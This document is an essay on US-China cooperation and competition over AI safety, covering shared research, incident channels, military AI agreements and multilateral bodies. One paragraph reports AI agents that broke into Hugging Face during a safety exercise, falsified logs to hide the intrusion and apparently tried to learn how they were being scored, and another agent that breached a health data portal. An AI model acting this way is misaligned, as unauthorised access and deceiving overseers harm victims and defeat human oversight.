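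Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gives companies a larger role. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second is harder to take alone, because a company would have to slow down without knowing whether its rivals would follow.

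### Which research can rivals safely share?

Safety research is a good test of whether states can keep cooperation separate from competition, because some of it also makes AI more powerful. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four ways that working with a rival could backfire on a state. The research could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than the state, or expose secrets such as the weak points of a power grid. The rival could also use the joint work to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

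They then examine four areas of research for these risks.

| Area | Example | Main risks | Why the risks may be manageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware, or a partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Many methods only confirm facts both sides already know, and outsiders can search open designs for flaws |
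| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States bend the standards to suit themselves | The partners write down existing knowledge and need not touch each other's systems |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build stronger or harmful AI | Simple testing software reveals little |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | Methods that draw out a model's full ability also help to improve it | Partners can test less sensitive traits, such as bias |

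Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols less challenging than the other two areas, though they do not advise against work on those. They leave the benefits of each area to later research, so the safest area may not be the most useful. Protocols carry little risk partly because they restate what both sides already know. A joint test of whether models can help make a pathogen could prevent more harm, but it could also teach a rival more.

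A government deciding whether to share a safety method with a rival has to weigh the accidents this could prevent against how much it could strengthen the rival's AI. Suppose an accident with the rival's AI would do our country 100 units of harm, and the method would cut the chance of one from 10 to 8 per cent. Sharing it would then reduce our expected harm by 2 units. If the method also strengthens the rival's AI in a way that does us 1 unit of harm, we should still share it, but if that does us 3 units of harm, we should not. A government that expects AI to decide who dominates the world will expect great harm from helping a rival and find little it can share.

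Researchers already cooperate much more than governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Cooperation has also helped China catch up. Microsoft opened a research institution in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field.

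### From Geneva to Washington, 2024–26

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. By Sullivan's account, it produced no significant results, although the two sides identified areas for more work. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This one sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere, so China had to differ openly from Russia to agree to it.

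Sullivan values the statement because it showed that the two governments could manage a risk together while competing. But they gave up little by agreeing to it since, as he admits, hardly any reasonable person wants AI to control nuclear weapons. The words he quotes also cover only the decision to use the weapons, although Bucknall and colleagues describe the statement as including a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. A country could comply with the quoted words while using AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets to its president.

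In July 2026 AI agents gave governments a more immediate reason to talk. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. METR, which investigated, reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the exercise was scoring them. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's account of both cases, thinks unauthorised access of this kind would be a likely reason to use an incident channel. If the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Chinese officials might well have suspected American intelligence of the breach.

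At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to create such a channel, and each government published its own account. The White House's wording in the table comes from its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version comes from Mint's report on the foreign ministry's statements.

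| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | To discuss risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |

The two accounts differ mostly over the name. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and suggested further discussion. The wording could matter in practice, because any serious failure of an AI system might qualify under Trump's meaning, while no incident so far would qualify under the usual meaning of "superintelligence".

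Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. The analysts who spoke to VOA suggested some answers. Kyle Chan would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and wants news of anything affecting nuclear command to reach both leaders quickly. Triolo thinks each country must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, so that its government learns of them and can warn the other.

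Even a government that knows about an accident may prefer to say nothing. Suppose one country's agents damage a network in another. If the victim notices and gets no explanation, there is a 20 per cent chance that it retaliates. A warning cuts that chance to 5 per cent but guarantees that the victim knows. Retaliation would do the first country 100 units of harm, and explaining the accident would reveal secrets worth 5 units. The expected loss from sending a warning is then 10 units. The expected loss from staying silent is 20 units if the victim is certain to notice, but only 2 if there is a 10 per cent chance that it will. The first country should therefore warn only if it thinks the victim is more than 50 per cent likely to notice without being told.

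With numbers like these, governments would use the channel to report conspicuous accidents but leave out many of those they could hide. The channel could still prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war. It would help less if a laboratory quietly lost control of a model, unless both countries also promised to report such cases and had some way to discover them.

### What the November meetings added

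Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the US side in the talks with China. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, he said the new dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let either side warn the other promptly of serious incidents. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The September fact sheet had mentioned only an exchange of views. By Bucknall and colleagues' analysis, the risk of sharing these practices would depend on which ones were shared, since general testing procedures reveal little, but techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities could help a rival.

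Bessent was just as clear about the rivalry, warning in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi again, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so the people who ran the safety talks were also tightening the controls.

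Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention military AI or describe a formal session of the dialogue.

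Bessent's two phrases would impose different limits. Requiring people to take part in "any" military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while a rule covering only "major" actions would allow it. Neither phrase defines taking part, and a commander with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation may approve it without thinking. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

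At a press conference after the trip, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins". He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, as long as these did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) adds that in September the United States had announced a new command to expand its military use of AI and drones. The command does not contradict the agreement if people still approve major attacks, but it will increase the number of decisions that machines could make.

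The 21 APEC economies did less. China had been expected to push for AI regulation as the summit's host, but the leaders' 23-point text only included praise for the forum's efforts to "advance discussions", such as its AI initiative, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

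### Cooperation beyond the two leaders

Other countries can act without waiting for the United States and China. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings. A UN advisory body had proposed the panel to report every year on AI's abilities, opportunities and risks. The panel had a precedent in a 2024 scientific report on AI safety that drew contributions from 30 countries, including the United States and China.

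A panel might change how governments see the danger of racing, though it cannot stop anyone from doing so. Two countries can fail to agree on a pause simply because they disagree about how risky racing is, and scientists from both countries might reduce that disagreement by examining the same evidence. Their findings would carry less weight if governments pressured the scientists, which Bucknall and colleagues consider a risk for this kind of report.

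China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its establishment was among the initiatives announced at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. China also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. In China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University contrasts these efforts with treating AI as a strategic asset to restrict through export controls and alliances. She wants countries to treat AI as a public good and calls for the United States and China to cooperate on safety standards and crisis communication.

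The contrast is too flattering to China, which tightened its own export controls in 2025 on rare earths that chip makers need. An organisation that trains officials and engineers around the world can also win customers for Chinese models, and Sullivan counts other countries' adoption of American and Chinese models as part of the race. The recipients may still benefit, because a country with no large AI company of its own is better off if the two powers compete to offer it training than if neither offers any.

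Researchers at Cambridge think the focus on two countries hides how much governments already agree on. Their project began with 714 policy documents from bodies such as the United Nations, the World Trade Organization and NATO. The MacArthur Foundation, which supports the work, says they found broad alignment and practical openings for cooperation in farming, education, cybersecurity, environmental monitoring and health care. By July 2026 the project had analysed 1,041 documents from nine bodies. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) concludes that organisations with very different members are converging on the same priorities without having negotiated them.

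Turbov gives transparency as an example. APEC's members want officials to keep the final say over decisions that AI supports. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations wants people to know when AI has affected a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. He argues that these rules achieve much the same thing, so countries can work together without adopting identical laws.

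Policy documents record what governments say they want, and they can agree on broad aims while avoiding the most important disputes. Two countries' shared interest in better crop forecasts, which pose no military threat, is weak evidence that either would accept a limit on training its most powerful models. The bodies Turbov discusses may do more to govern everyday uses of AI, and to give countries outside the race a voice, than to restrain the countries leading it. Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

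### Do talks and competition undermine each other?

Critics of cooperation worry that talks will give a rival time and information to catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. Critics can also point to the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

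But this danger depends on what the parties promise. The September agreement does not require American companies to slow down or hand over a model, so China can gain little time from it. Trump has also made clear that he does not want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA. The objection becomes stronger if the two sides start exchanging methods for testing models, and stronger still if they agree on a pause that only one of them keeps.

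Critics of competition make the opposite complaint, that chip controls and talk of winning destroy the trust that safety talks need. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule on remote access. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese scholar He Weiwen warns that the two countries must manage such disputes to keep relations from worsening. Brundage and Werner accept vigorous competition, but they too think China will take fewer precautions if it sees American AI as a threat to its government.

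In November, Xi met Trump three days after the new rule and still called for coordination on AI safety, which counts against the strongest version of this complaint. Chip controls at their current level evidently do not prevent talks. They may still limit what the talks achieve, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows what it would have offered without them. China might, for instance, be less willing to let inspectors count its chips if it expected the United States to use the count to tighten controls.

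Bessent answered that a promise to keep people in charge of major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". That is plausible here, since neither country wants a machine to start a war by mistake. The same argument would not apply to a limit on AI training, which would directly affect which country leads. The two governments have so far chosen subjects where they could agree without giving up anything in the race, which may explain why their agreements survived the chip dispute.

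McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can allow, but he expects talks to help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". Sullivan, who spent more than a year on one sentence, wrote that there is no low-hanging fruit with China.

There is little evidence that the talks have changed what either country does. In 2024, neither was known to be planning to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so the November statement may have changed nothing. The military agreement of 2026 is too recent and too vague to judge. Washington tightened its chip controls in the middle of the talks, and Trump did not soften his language about winning.

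The first sign of a change could come from domestic rules. If both governments required AI companies to report serious incidents, assigned a technical office to assess them and published the threshold for telling the other side, they would have incidents to report through the channel. A warning about an accident that the other country had not yet discovered would be better evidence, because by the earlier calculation a government considering only its immediate interests would have kept quiet.
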